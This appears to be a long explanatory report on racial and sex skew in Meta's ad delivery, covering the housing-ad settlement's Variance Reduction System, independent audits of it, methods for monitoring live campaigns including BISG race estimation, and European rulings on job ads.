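Housing ads here include ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals as well as homes. VRS corrects only the delivery of these ads. If a landlord targets a mostly white town, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and VRS will try to match that audience's racial makeup.

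### How the settlement measures skew

The settlement compares two numbers for each group:

- The **eligible ratio** is the group's share of all the impressions that people in the ad's eligible audience received from every advertiser on Meta in the previous 30 days.
- The **delivery ratio** is the group's share of this ad's impressions.

Imana and colleagues give the formula that combines them, which adds up the differences for all the groups and halves the total:

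**Variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. With two groups, the settlement's variance is the size of the skew, regardless of which group it favours. This differs from the meaning of "variance" in statistics.

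For race, Meta uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. It estimates how many people are in each from surnames and zip codes. If the eligible ratios were 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and the delivery ratios were 20%, 22%, 46% and 12%, the differences would add up to 18 points and the variance would be half that, or 9%.

### How VRS decides whose bid to raise

Meta's engineers describe the design in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023). VRS works in a loop:

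1. After a set number of impressions, Meta counts how many went to each group. It adds random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy.
2. It compares the counts with the eligible ratios to find which groups are getting too few impressions.
3. When someone in the eligible audience opens the app, the controller, which is the part trained with RL, receives an embedding of that person. Meta trained the embedding to predict clicks. The controller also receives the sign of the current variance, which shows whether a group is above or below its eligible ratio.
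4. The controller decides whether to raise the ad's bid for this person.
5. The auction takes place, and any impression the ad wins goes into the next count.

A raise is just large enough to bring the ad level with the highest total value in the auction. In the terms of the auction formula used earlier, the bid is multiplied by:

**(highest total value − ad quality) ÷ (bid × estimated action rate)**

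For example, if an apartment ad's bid times its action rate is 0.040 and its quality score is 0.010, its total value is 0.050. To match an ad for running shoes with a total value of 0.062, the apartment ad needs a bid multiplier of (0.062 − 0.010) ÷ 0.040 = 1.3. Meta also tested a version that could lower a bid until the ad matched the lowest total value in the auction.

The controller has to learn whose bids to raise without knowing anyone's sex or race. It trains on batches of impressions, all won with raised bids, and receives one score for each batch. A raise is correct if it helps a group that was getting too few impressions. With *k* raises in a batch, of which *x* were correct, the score is:

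**R = x − (k − x) = 2x − k**

If women were getting too few impressions and 60 of the next 100 went to women, the score would be 60 − 40 = 20. The controller would receive no data on which 60 people were women.

The controller can still estimate this by comparing batches. Suppose there are two kinds of embedding, A and B. A batch with 80 A's and 20 B's scores 20, and a batch with 30 A's and 70 B's scores −30. The only scores per person that fit both totals are 0.4 for an A and −0.6 for a B, so 70% of the A's and 20% of the B's were women. The controller should therefore raise bids for A's when women are getting too few impressions. Real embeddings vary much more than this, and the privacy noise alters every score, so a neural network has to estimate the scores per person from many batches.

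Timmaraju and colleagues point out that the problem simplifies to something like a bandit problem. Once each person has an estimated score, the controller can evaluate each raise separately, without planning a long sequence of actions. VRS is therefore RL in the same loose sense as Pinterest's daily choice of controller settings.

VRS has separate controllers for sex and race, and their outputs can conflict. If an ad is reaching too few women and too many white people, the sex controller will favour raising the bid for a white woman and the race controller won't. VRS combines their decisions by voting. Timmaraju and colleagues tried two ways of giving more weight to the trait with the larger variance, but equal votes worked best.

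### What the embedding must contain

The controller changes the sex and racial makeup of an ad's audience without being given anyone's sex or race, so embeddings trained on clicks must contain information about both. If they didn't, the controller would raise bids for men and women equally often and couldn't move women's share towards the target.

This is an inference from how VRS works, since Timmaraju and colleagues don't report how accurately the embeddings predict either trait. The predictions needn't be accurate for individuals, because a weak pattern can shift the average over thousands of auctions. Some of the information about race could come from where people live, which is also one of the two things Meta uses to estimate race.

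In an ordinary ad system, a bidder trained to get more clicks could receive the same embeddings and learn to bid less for the people for whom VRS raises bids. VRS is not evidence that any bidder does this.

### Meta's results

Meta tested VRS in a simulator and then on live housing ads for two weeks. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, it compared the share whose variance exceeded 10% with the share in a control group without VRS.

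| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could only raise bids | 84% fewer | 54% fewer | 51% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Could raise or lower bids | 92% fewer | 76% fewer | 68% fewer | 54% fewer |

If 20 in every 100 ads had been above the threshold for sex without VRS, about five would still have been above it with the better version. For race, about nine would have been.

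The simulator overstated the benefit in every case, by 14 to 30 percentage points. The largest gap was for sex in the version that could only raise bids. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra software needed to run VRS live and to differences between simulated and real auctions.

Lowering bids helped because an ad can win even when its bid isn't raised. If men are already getting too many impressions, the ad may still win the next auction for a man at its normal bid. Lowering the bid prevents this, but the ad isn't necessarily shown to someone else instead.

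### Did it meet the targets?

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below a threshold. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set targets that rose in three stages. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share with a variance by race of no more than 10% had to reach 72.2% by the end of April 2023, 76.1% by the end of August and 81.0% by the end of December.

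Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results every four months. Its reports for the last four months of 2023 and for May to August 2024 show that Meta met every target. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Measure | Final target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
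| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Even after VRS, nearly a third of these ads had a variance by race above 5% in the summer of 2024. Chance will inevitably push some ads above 5%, especially small ones. If each of an ad's 300 impressions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the variance by sex would still exceed 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, it would do so for about one ad in 700. A separate set of targets, which also covered smaller ads with at least 300 impressions, was slightly lower.

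These checks had limits. Meta proposed Guidehouse, with the government's consent, and paid for its work. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) reports the same coverage as Meta to one decimal place. But Guidehouse calculated it from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse had no data on individual viewers, so it also tested Meta's method on invented data. The settlement did allow it to ask for anything else it considered necessary.

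The review did find one fault in the samples of people that Meta uses to estimate an ad's eligible ratio. These samples normally contain 6,000 people, but according to the March edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), about a tenth of those in late 2023 contained less than three-quarters of the number requested. Guidehouse treated 385 people as enough because a sample of that size has a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is as wide as the stricter threshold, so a single sample of 385 couldn't reliably show whether an ad had met it.

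More than 99.7% of the samples had at least 385 people, and most had far more. Guidehouse calculated that the samples below that size could not have changed the outcome, even though Meta met one of the race targets by only 1.2 percentage points.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues collected their own data instead of relying on Meta's. They ran 36 pairs of ads, each pair consisting of the same ad with and without VRS. They later found an error in some of the figures for men and published corrected results.

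The researchers couldn't run a real housing ad without VRS, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and may reject unlabelled ones. Instead, they labelled one copy of each of six other ads as housing, which should have turned VRS on. The ads were for a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad three times for sex and three times for race. Every copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

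Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Skew by sex was smaller to begin with, as 15 of the 18 ads without VRS already had a variance below 5%, so the test provides little evidence of how well VRS handles a large skew by sex.

Imana and colleagues had to estimate the baseline from the VRS ads themselves, which was a weakness because those ads were then bound to look fairly close to it. But the ads' average audience was 42% Black and 45% male, almost the same make-up as the matched audience described earlier.

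The test also measured everything that the housing label changes, which might include more than VRS. The two copies ran on different random parts of the voter list so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but one could have faced stronger competition from other advertisers. Chance differences between the audiences are unlikely to explain the results for race, because all 18 went in the same direction.

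### Fewer people for the same money

The ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12.0% more per person reached. These are largely the same result, because reaching 10% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

VRS can raise costs by buying impressions that the normal bid would have lost. At the invented prices used earlier, $7.50 per thousand impressions for men and $9.50 for women, the same budget buys 12% fewer impressions for an evenly mixed audience than for an all-male one. Advertisers pay the extra cost, and Meta doesn't show them how VRS has changed their bids.

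A system can also equalise an audience by levelling down, which means showing the ad less to the group that was seeing it more, without showing it any more to the others. In 2024, Baumann and co-authors found in simulations that fairness rules for ads could have this effect unless they prevented total impressions from falling, and VRS has no rule that does this.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less when VRS was on. One of these pairs compared Black and white people, and the other three compared men and women. In a fifth pair, the ad lost many viewers in one racial group without gaining a similar number in the other.

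The same thing could happen with apartment ads, and missing one of those matters more than missing an ad for a hair product. In a made-up example, VRS reduces the number of white people who see an apartment ad from 600 to 450 and the number of Black people from 400 to 380. The audience is more equal, but 20 fewer Black people see the ad. The test didn't measure how often this happens with real housing ads.

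### Job and credit ads

In 2023 Meta said it was extending VRS to job and credit ads, although the settlement didn't require this. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad with each label for three audiences.

| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job | 55–60% |
| Credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the job and credit labels, measured against the estimated baseline of 42%, stayed above 10% every time. VRS may have had a small effect under these labels, but it was far smaller than under the housing label.

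This was a single ad, not a real job or credit ad, so Meta's system might treat genuine ones differently. But the housing copy was equally artificial, and VRS corrected it. The most likely explanation is that Meta used looser settings where no court was checking the results. Meta had not published targets for job and credit ads, so outsiders couldn't tell whether VRS was working as intended.

The comparison also strengthens the main test, because if just putting an ad in one of Meta's special categories had changed its audience, the job and credit labels should have had about the same effect as the housing label.

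### What the targets leave out

Meta met targets that the government had accepted, so both were responsible for what the targets did not measure. Imana and colleagues identify three gaps in the targets. The third is that Meta can meet them by levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off instead of improving outcomes for the other group.

**The variance measure counts impressions, not people.** If an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, men and women each receive half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the ad's variance is zero. Upturn (2025), a US non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, makes the same criticism. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, would solve this, and Meta already reports it to advertisers.

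**The coverage figure gives every ad equal weight**, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this might matter using a sample of about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public Ad Library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target allows 19% of ads to have a variance above 10%. If these were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of the sample's impressions, compared with 19% if Meta picked them at random.

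Housing ads may not vary in size as much as political ads, and there is no evidence that Meta exploited this gap. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300, so the smallest ads did worst. Chance would produce this pattern, but the figures don't show how the very largest ads did. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

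An ad can also meet these thresholds while excluding a group entirely. Suppose Black people's eligible ratio for an ad is 9%, and the ad reaches none of them. The other groups together receive 9 percentage points more than their share, so the variance is 9%. The ad would meet the 10% threshold but not the 5% one. A rule based on each group's difference as a percentage of its own eligible ratio would catch this, but it would be harder to meet for small groups, where a few impressions make a large percentage difference.

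### Splitting the budget instead

Making an audience more equal can cost less than it did under VRS. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of one $20 campaign using VRS, and repeated the comparison 36 times with the same six ads.

In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person. One possible reason is that a campaign aimed only at women can target the cheapest impressions among women, while VRS raises the bid to match the highest bid in whichever auction it is in.

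Imana and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. At the invented prices, spending $8.50 on each group buys 1,133 impressions for men and 895 for women, so women receive 44% of the total. If the eligible audience is evenly split, the variance is 6%, which is within the 10% threshold but not the 5% one. Meta could correct this by adjusting the budgets, since it knows what each group costs.

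Most advertisers couldn't use this method themselves. They don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and when Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate job ads for men and women, Facebook rejected the ads. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget on the advertiser's behalf, using the same estimates of race that it uses for VRS.

Splitting the budget by race would require Meta to assign each person to a race before deciding which campaign could reach them, whereas VRS uses estimated race only to count groups of viewers. The government's 2022 lawsuit objected to Meta classifying users by protected traits, so a company might reasonably fear that sorting people by race, even to treat them equally, would bring another lawsuit. Splitting the budget by sex would avoid the errors in estimating race but would raise the same legal question.

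Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could also keep VRS but change how total value affects the price of a housing ad, so that the platform bears some of the cost, or require that VRS never reduce the total number of impressions. They also suggest letting people turn off personalised delivery for housing, job and credit ads.

### After June 2026

It is unclear whether the settlement ended on 27 June 2026 as planned, and whether Meta still runs VRS. As of December 2025, the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, listed five reports from Guidehouse, the last updated in December 2024. At least three more four-month periods had ended by December 2025. The settlement required Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the government but did not require it to publish them, so the reviews may have continued without public reports.

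The order to run VRS ended with the agreement, but so did the government's promise not to bring another Fair Housing Act case over the same kind of targeting and delivery. The possibility of another case gives Meta some reason to keep correcting its housing ads, even if no court is checking them.

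## How can a running campaign be monitored when nobody records race?

A court settlement specified how Meta should measure skew in housing ads. A platform or advertiser that wants to catch skew in other ads while they are still running has to design its own monitor. It must decide what to record, what to compare the audience with and how large a gap should trigger an alert. To check for racial skew, it must also estimate race, because it has no record of it.

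### What to log

Suppose an employer in Chicago is advertising for a bookkeeper. The platform can log every auction the ad enters, including those it loses. Each entry needs:

- the time, and the versions of the bidding policy and click predictor in use
- the predicted click rate, λ and the bid
- the result, and the price that would have won
- a code for the viewer, so that the monitor can count people as well as impressions

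Records of lost auctions help identify the cause of a skew. If the system bids $8 per thousand impressions for both men and women but loses more auctions for women, women cost more to reach. If it bids $8 for men and $7 for women, the skew comes from its predictions or its bidding policy.

Sex and estimated race belong in a separate table that the bidder can't read. The monitor joins the two tables only to produce totals.

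### The baseline decides the verdict

Suppose, in an invented example, that women make up 52% of the bookkeeping ad's audience, whether one counts people or impressions, and that the monitor raises an alarm at a skew of 5 percentage points. Whether the alarm goes off depends on the baseline to which the 52% is compared.

| Baseline | Women's share | Skew | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 50% | 2 points towards women | No |
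| Eligible audience, weighted by ads seen in the past 30 days | 55% | 3 points towards men | No |
| Qualified people who are online | 62% | 10 points towards men | Yes |
| People the platform predicts will be interested | 50% | 2 points towards women | No |
| Randomly delivered holdout | 58% | 6 points towards men | Yes |

The second row is the settlement's baseline. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta's engineers, defends it on the grounds that targeting doesn't depend on the ranking algorithms and that Meta's rules already restrict targeting for housing, job and credit ads. The paper adds that the baseline's meaning depends on how one views targeting. If the targeting selects qualified people, matching the baseline gives them an equal chance of seeing the ad, whatever their group. If the targeting is only a rough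 guess at who might be interested, matching the baseline equalises the groups without considering qualifications. The second reading fits this ad better, because targeting "adults in Chicago" doesn't select for bookkeeping skills.

Imana and colleagues' 2021 test of job ads used qualified people who were online as the baseline. They couldn't see who those people were, so they compared ads for similar jobs. A platform where members list their skills could estimate this baseline directly, though the estimate would miss people with incomplete profiles.

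In a randomly delivered holdout, the platform shows the ad on a small random share of the occasions when an eligible person opens the app, regardless of predictions, bids and prices. The holdout reflects who was online during this campaign, which a 30-day average can miss. It also reveals a skew caused by the higher price of reaching women, which a paired-ad test mostly cancels out. The platform gives up what the winning advertisers would have paid, or about $100 for a holdout of 10,000 impressions at $10 per thousand.

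### Is a skew acceptable if it reflects interest?

There is a reasonable case for uneven delivery. If more men than women want a product, showing the ad equally to both spends money on people who will scroll past it, and fewer interested people of either sex hear about the product. Few people would object if an ad for beard oil reached mostly men.

Platforms infer interest from how people responded to ads the platforms chose to show them. Imana and colleagues point out in their study of VRS that these signals are imperfect and may not match people's true interests. A holdout can test whether they do. Suppose the predicted click rates for the bookkeeping ad are 2.0% for women and 2.8% for men, but the rates in the holdout are 2.7% and 2.8%. Women then make up 57% of interested people, instead of the 50% implied by the predictions. Against the 57% baseline, the ad is skewed 5 points towards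 men, although it had seemed to be skewed 2 points towards women.

The holdout has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance. If it has 10,000 impressions, 5,800 of them shown to women, it produces about 157 clicks from women where the model predicted 116, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With 1,000 impressions the numbers are 16 and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a platform would have to combine the results of many similar ads.

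Even a holdout can't measure what people would want if they had seen different ads for the past ten years. A woman who has rarely seen ads for a certain kind of job may ignore the first one that reaches her. Interest measured in a holdout is still a fair baseline for shoe or beard oil ads. But ads for jobs, housing and credit are partly meant to reach people who haven't yet considered the opportunity, so qualified people are a better baseline. If the platform can't identify those people, the holdout's audience is the best substitute.

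### How many people are enough?

When a group's true share of the audience is *p* and the monitor has *n* independent observations, the 95% margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

For a group with a 50% share, the margin of error is ±5.7 points with 300 impressions, ±3.1 with 1,000 and ±1.0 with 10,000. A 5-point threshold is therefore unreliable for ads with few impressions. With 300 impressions, an ad with a true skew of 7 points would have a measured skew below 5 about a quarter of the time.

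Impressions are not independent if the same person sees the ad repeatedly. Suppose 500 people see an ad once and 125 people see it four times, for 1,000 impressions in all. The number of independent observations these are worth is the square of the total divided by the sum of each person's squared count:

**1,000² ÷ (500 × 1² + 125 × 4²) = 400**

The margin grows from ±3.1 points to ±4.9. Counting each person once, when they first see the ad, is simpler and also avoids the settlement's problem of measuring impressions instead of people.

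A platform that monitors many campaigns will get false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 campaigns are skewed, a test at the 5% level might catch 40 of them, but it would also flag about 48 of the 950 fair campaigns. More than half of the 88 alarms would then be false. The platform can test those 88 campaigns again on new viewers, which would leave about 32 real alarms and two or three false ones.

Very large campaigns have the opposite problem. With a million viewers, a skew of 0.2 points is statistically significant but hardly matters. An alarm should therefore require both strong evidence and a skew above a stated size.

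### Checking every hour

The formulas above apply to a monitor that checks the result once, at a time chosen in advance. A live monitor checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If it tests a fair campaign at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If it keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

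A sequential test lets a monitor check the results repeatedly while the campaign runs. Suppose the baseline audience is 50% women and the monitor wants to detect a drop to 40%. The monitor starts with a score of 1. For each new woman who sees the ad, it multiplies the score by 0.8, which is 40% ÷ 50%. For each new man, it multiplies the score by 1.2, which is 60% ÷ 50%. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the ad is fair, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the monitor checks.

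After 100 people, 40 of them women, the score is 0.8⁴⁰ × 1.2⁶⁰, or about 7.5, so monitoring continues. At that rate, the score would reach 20 after about 150 people. If women's true share were 45%, this score would show no clear trend, but multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1 would detect that smaller skew after about 600 people. The monitor can keep several scores, including some for a skew towards women, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20. The 5% guarantee still holds, though each skew takes somewhat longer to detect.

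The baseline also has to follow the time of day. If 60% of the eligible people online at noon are women, the multipliers for noon must use 60%. Otherwise the monitor could attribute to the bidder a skew that comes from who is online at noon.

### Restarting after retraining

A score is evidence about one policy. Suppose the first 1,000 people saw the bookkeeping ad under a fair policy, and the score fell below one hundred-millionth. The platform then retrains the bidder, and the new policy reaches an audience that is 40% women. If the monitor kept the old score, it would raise the alarm only after about 1,160 people had seen the ad under the new policy, compared with about 150 if it reset the score to 1.

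The monitor also needs to restart whenever the click predictor is retrained, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With monthly retraining and a threshold of 20, a fair campaign has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to 240 keeps that chance below 5%, but the monitor then needs about 270 people to detect the same skew.

Because advertisers don't know when a platform retrains its models, they can use a method called CUSUM. It keeps the score from falling below 1, so a long fair period can't hide a later change. With a threshold of 10,000, a fair campaign would reach at least 10,000 people on average before a false alarm, and a drop to 40% women would trigger an alarm after at most about 460 people.

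### Estimating race from a name and an address

All this assumes the monitor knows each viewer's group. Platforms usually know users' sex and age, but US researchers and companies, including Meta, often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Lenders particularly need it because US law generally forbids them to ask about race except for home mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which checks lenders for discrimination, explains its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

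BISG starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the two ingredients, which combine as:

**P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race**

According to the CFPB, 73% of Americans named Smith are white. This example assumes that another 22% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. It also assumes that a viewer named Smith lives in a zip code that is home to 40 of every 100,000 Black adults in the country and 4 of every 100,000 non-Black adults.

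| Group | Share of Smiths | Living in this zip code, per 100,000 | Product | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73% | 4 | 2.92 | 24% |
| Black | 22% | 40 | 8.80 | 74% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 4 | 0.20 | 2% |

The address changes the estimate for Smith from probably white to probably Black. If the same person moved to a zip code that held an equal share of each group's total population, the estimate would return to 73% white. This reliance on address can cause errors. Research by Argyle and Barber, cited in *STRATA* (2025), found that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

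BISG also assumes that among people of one race, surname and place are unrelated. That fails if, for example, Black families named Smith are concentrated in certain states. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census surname files also leave out many minority surnames because those names are rare.

### Who gets the wrong label?

The CFPB compared BISG estimates with the race that 190,435 mortgage applicants had reported. The correlation between the estimated probability and the reported group was 0.83 for Asian and Pacific Islander, 0.81 for Hispanic, 0.77 for white and 0.70 for Black applicants. It was only 0.06 for Native American applicants, so BISG would be of almost no use for monitoring how a campaign treats them.

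Turning the probabilities into labels adds more error. When the CFPB counted only people with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic, it found 8,314, but 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. Adding up everyone's probabilities gave 11,516, much closer to the reported number, so the CFPB uses the probabilities directly. Meta instead assigns a label when the probability passes 50%.

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. *STRATA* reports an overall BISG error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters. But *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, applied BISG with a 50% threshold to 100,000 North Carolina voters and found that about half of those labelled Black were not Black. Most of those mislabelled voters were white. About 18% of the voters labelled white were not white.

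Surname changes at marriage are another source of error. A Hispanic woman who takes her white husband's surname, Smith, becomes more likely to be classified as white. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) warns that such errors don't average out if these women also differ in the outcome under study. The errors could therefore bias a monitor that looks for skew against Hispanic women in particular.

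Adding first names helps somewhat. *ℓBISG* (2026) tested a variant built on name lists from a large language model and found that first names lowered error in most of its county-level comparisons.

### How wrong labels hide a skew

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann worked out what these errors do to a paired-ad test. In their example, an auditor uses BISG to build an audience of 30,000 people, half labelled Black and half white. In fact, only 9,621 are Black and 19,460 are white. The platform shows one ad to everybody at the same rate. It shows the other at a rate 13% lower for Black people and 13% higher for everyone else.

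| What the auditor uses | Black share, skewed ad | Black share, neutral ad | Gap | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race, with a balanced audience | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
| BISG labels | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
| BISG labels, corrected | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

The test is one-sided, so a Z above 1.64 counts as significant. With BISG labels, the auditor would miss the skew.

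Their correction works backwards from the platform's totals. Let R be the ordinary delivery rate and S the skew, so that Black people see the ad at a rate of R × S and everyone else at R × (2 − S). The platform reports that the skewed ad reached 976 people from the list labelled Black and 1,065 from the list labelled white. Using the known error rates, the auditor can write:

**976 = 15,000 × R × [0.497S + 0.503(2 − S)]**

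**1,065 = 15,000 × R × [0.144S + 0.856(2 − S)]**

Here 0.497 is the fraction of people labelled Black who are Black, and 0.144 is the fraction of people labelled white who are Black. Solving the two equations gives R = 0.065 and S = 0.87. The auditor can then calculate that about 544 Black and 1,429 white people saw the ad.

This recovers the size of the skew, but the corrected Z of 3.73 is too high. The correction enlarges both the measured gap and its chance variation by a factor of about 2.5, but the test omits the extra variation because it treats the corrected counts as direct observations. Including that variation brings Z back to about 1.4. Without it, a fair pair of ads would fail the test about a quarter of the time instead of 5%. The three researchers acknowledge that their method models the expected error but not its variance, and they tested it in simulations, not on live ads.

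A monitor should therefore use the correction to estimate how large a skew is, and collect more data to find out whether it is real. In this example, an auditor with BISG labels would need eight to nine times as many people to be as certain as one who knew everyone's race. A stricter BISG threshold also helps, but it excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% reduced the white share of people labelled Black from 47% to 38%.

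The researchers also proved that labelling errors can shrink a measured skew but cannot enlarge or create one. The proof assumes that delivery responds to people's true race. If delivery depended on neighbourhood instead, BISG labels might match neighbourhood more closely than true race does, and the measured skew could be too large. The paper cites a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues in which inferred race understated some disparities and overstated others, but still tended to get their direction right.

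Platforms have more options because they hold data on individuals. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe BIRDiE, which uses such data to correct estimates based on BISG. On North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. According to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, the error from marriage is likely to persist even with this correction.

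### The cost of privacy

A monitor's log links people's estimated race to the ads they saw, so a leak could do real harm. VRS adds noise to its counts to protect privacy, but the noise makes small skews harder to detect.

VRS adds fresh noise to each batch of impressions, and the more often it adds noise, the harder monitoring becomes. Suppose each batch contains 100 impressions and the noise in each count is typically about 10. After ten batches, the noise in each group's total is typically about 10 × √10, or 32. For an ad with 1,000 impressions split evenly between two groups, this widens the margin of error from ±3.1 points to about ±5.4. Adding noise only once, at the end, would widen it to about ±3.4. For an ad with 300 impressions, three noisy batches widen the margin from ±5.7 points to nearly ±10.

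Meta has not published its batch size or the strength of its privacy guarantee, according to Imana and colleagues' study of VRS, so outsiders can't calculate the real margin. Imana and colleagues also question why the race estimates need such protection, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can run BISG. Their objection is fair for the estimates but less convincing for the record of which ads each person saw. A platform could protect that record with less loss of accuracy by using larger batches, though its alarms would then be slower.

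### When the alarm goes off

For a platform, a sensible response would be:

1. **Check the data.** A fault in the surname matching can look like a change in the audience.
2. **Find the cause.** The lost auctions show whether the group became more expensive or the ad's bids for it fell.
3. **Keep the ad running under a safer policy.** This could be the last version that passed, or one that corrects bids as VRS does. Pausing a job ad would hide the job from everyone.
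4. **Count the people reached in each group**, to check that the correction hasn't just levelled down.
5. **Restart the score** and tell the advertiser what happened.

The employer in Chicago can do a simpler version for sex and age. It splits its $50 daily budget between two copies of the ad, one optimized for clicks and one for reach. The reach copy is a rough substitute for a random holdout. At $8.50 per thousand impressions, each copy gets about 2,900 impressions a day. If people see the ad one and a half times on average, that is about 1,950 people per copy, enough to measure the difference in women's share to within about 3 points. The employer should decide beforehand when to look at the result, or use a sequential test.

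The reach copy still has to compete on price, so the employer could miss a skew that affects both copies. If the employer finds a gap, it can move more of its budget to the reach goal, change the picture or also advertise elsewhere.

Race is much harder for an employer to monitor. It could use BISG to estimate race from its applicants' names and addresses, but with 60 applicants the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, even if BISG labelled everyone correctly. The employer would have to combine data from many campaigns to learn anything useful, and it still wouldn't know who had seen the ads and decided not to apply.

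## Who has been held responsible for finding and stopping it?

The employer in Chicago can test its own ad, and Meta can log every auction, but the law has rarely made either of them do it. The decisions that demand something specific have mostly fallen on Meta, and their demands differ a lot:

| Decision | Who must act | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US settlement on housing ads, 2022 | Meta | Measure each ad's audience, correct skew and meet numerical targets | Yes, until June 2026 |
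| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, February 2025 | Meta Ireland | Monitor the job-ad algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise it | No |
| Défenseur des droits, France, October 2025 | Meta Ireland and Facebook France | Make job ads non-discriminatory and report the measures within three months | No |
| Paris appeal court, January 2026 | Meta Ireland | Stop certain gambling ads from reappearing | Yes |

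### The tests behind the European decisions

The Dutch and French cases both began with experiments by Global Witness, the campaign group whose ad for mechanics in Britain reached almost only men. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and ran them as ads on Facebook for about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

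The French and Dutch ads were targeted only at adults who lived in either country or had recently been there, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). The ads' goal was link clicks.

| Where | Job | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Britain, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Britain, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
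| Netherlands | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Psychologist | 88% women |
| France | Pilot | 75% men |
| Six countries together | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

The British figures come from Global Witness. Most of the others come from Ekklesia, which reprinted Global Witness's 2023 announcement. The Dutch figure for mechanics is in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. The six countries were France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK.

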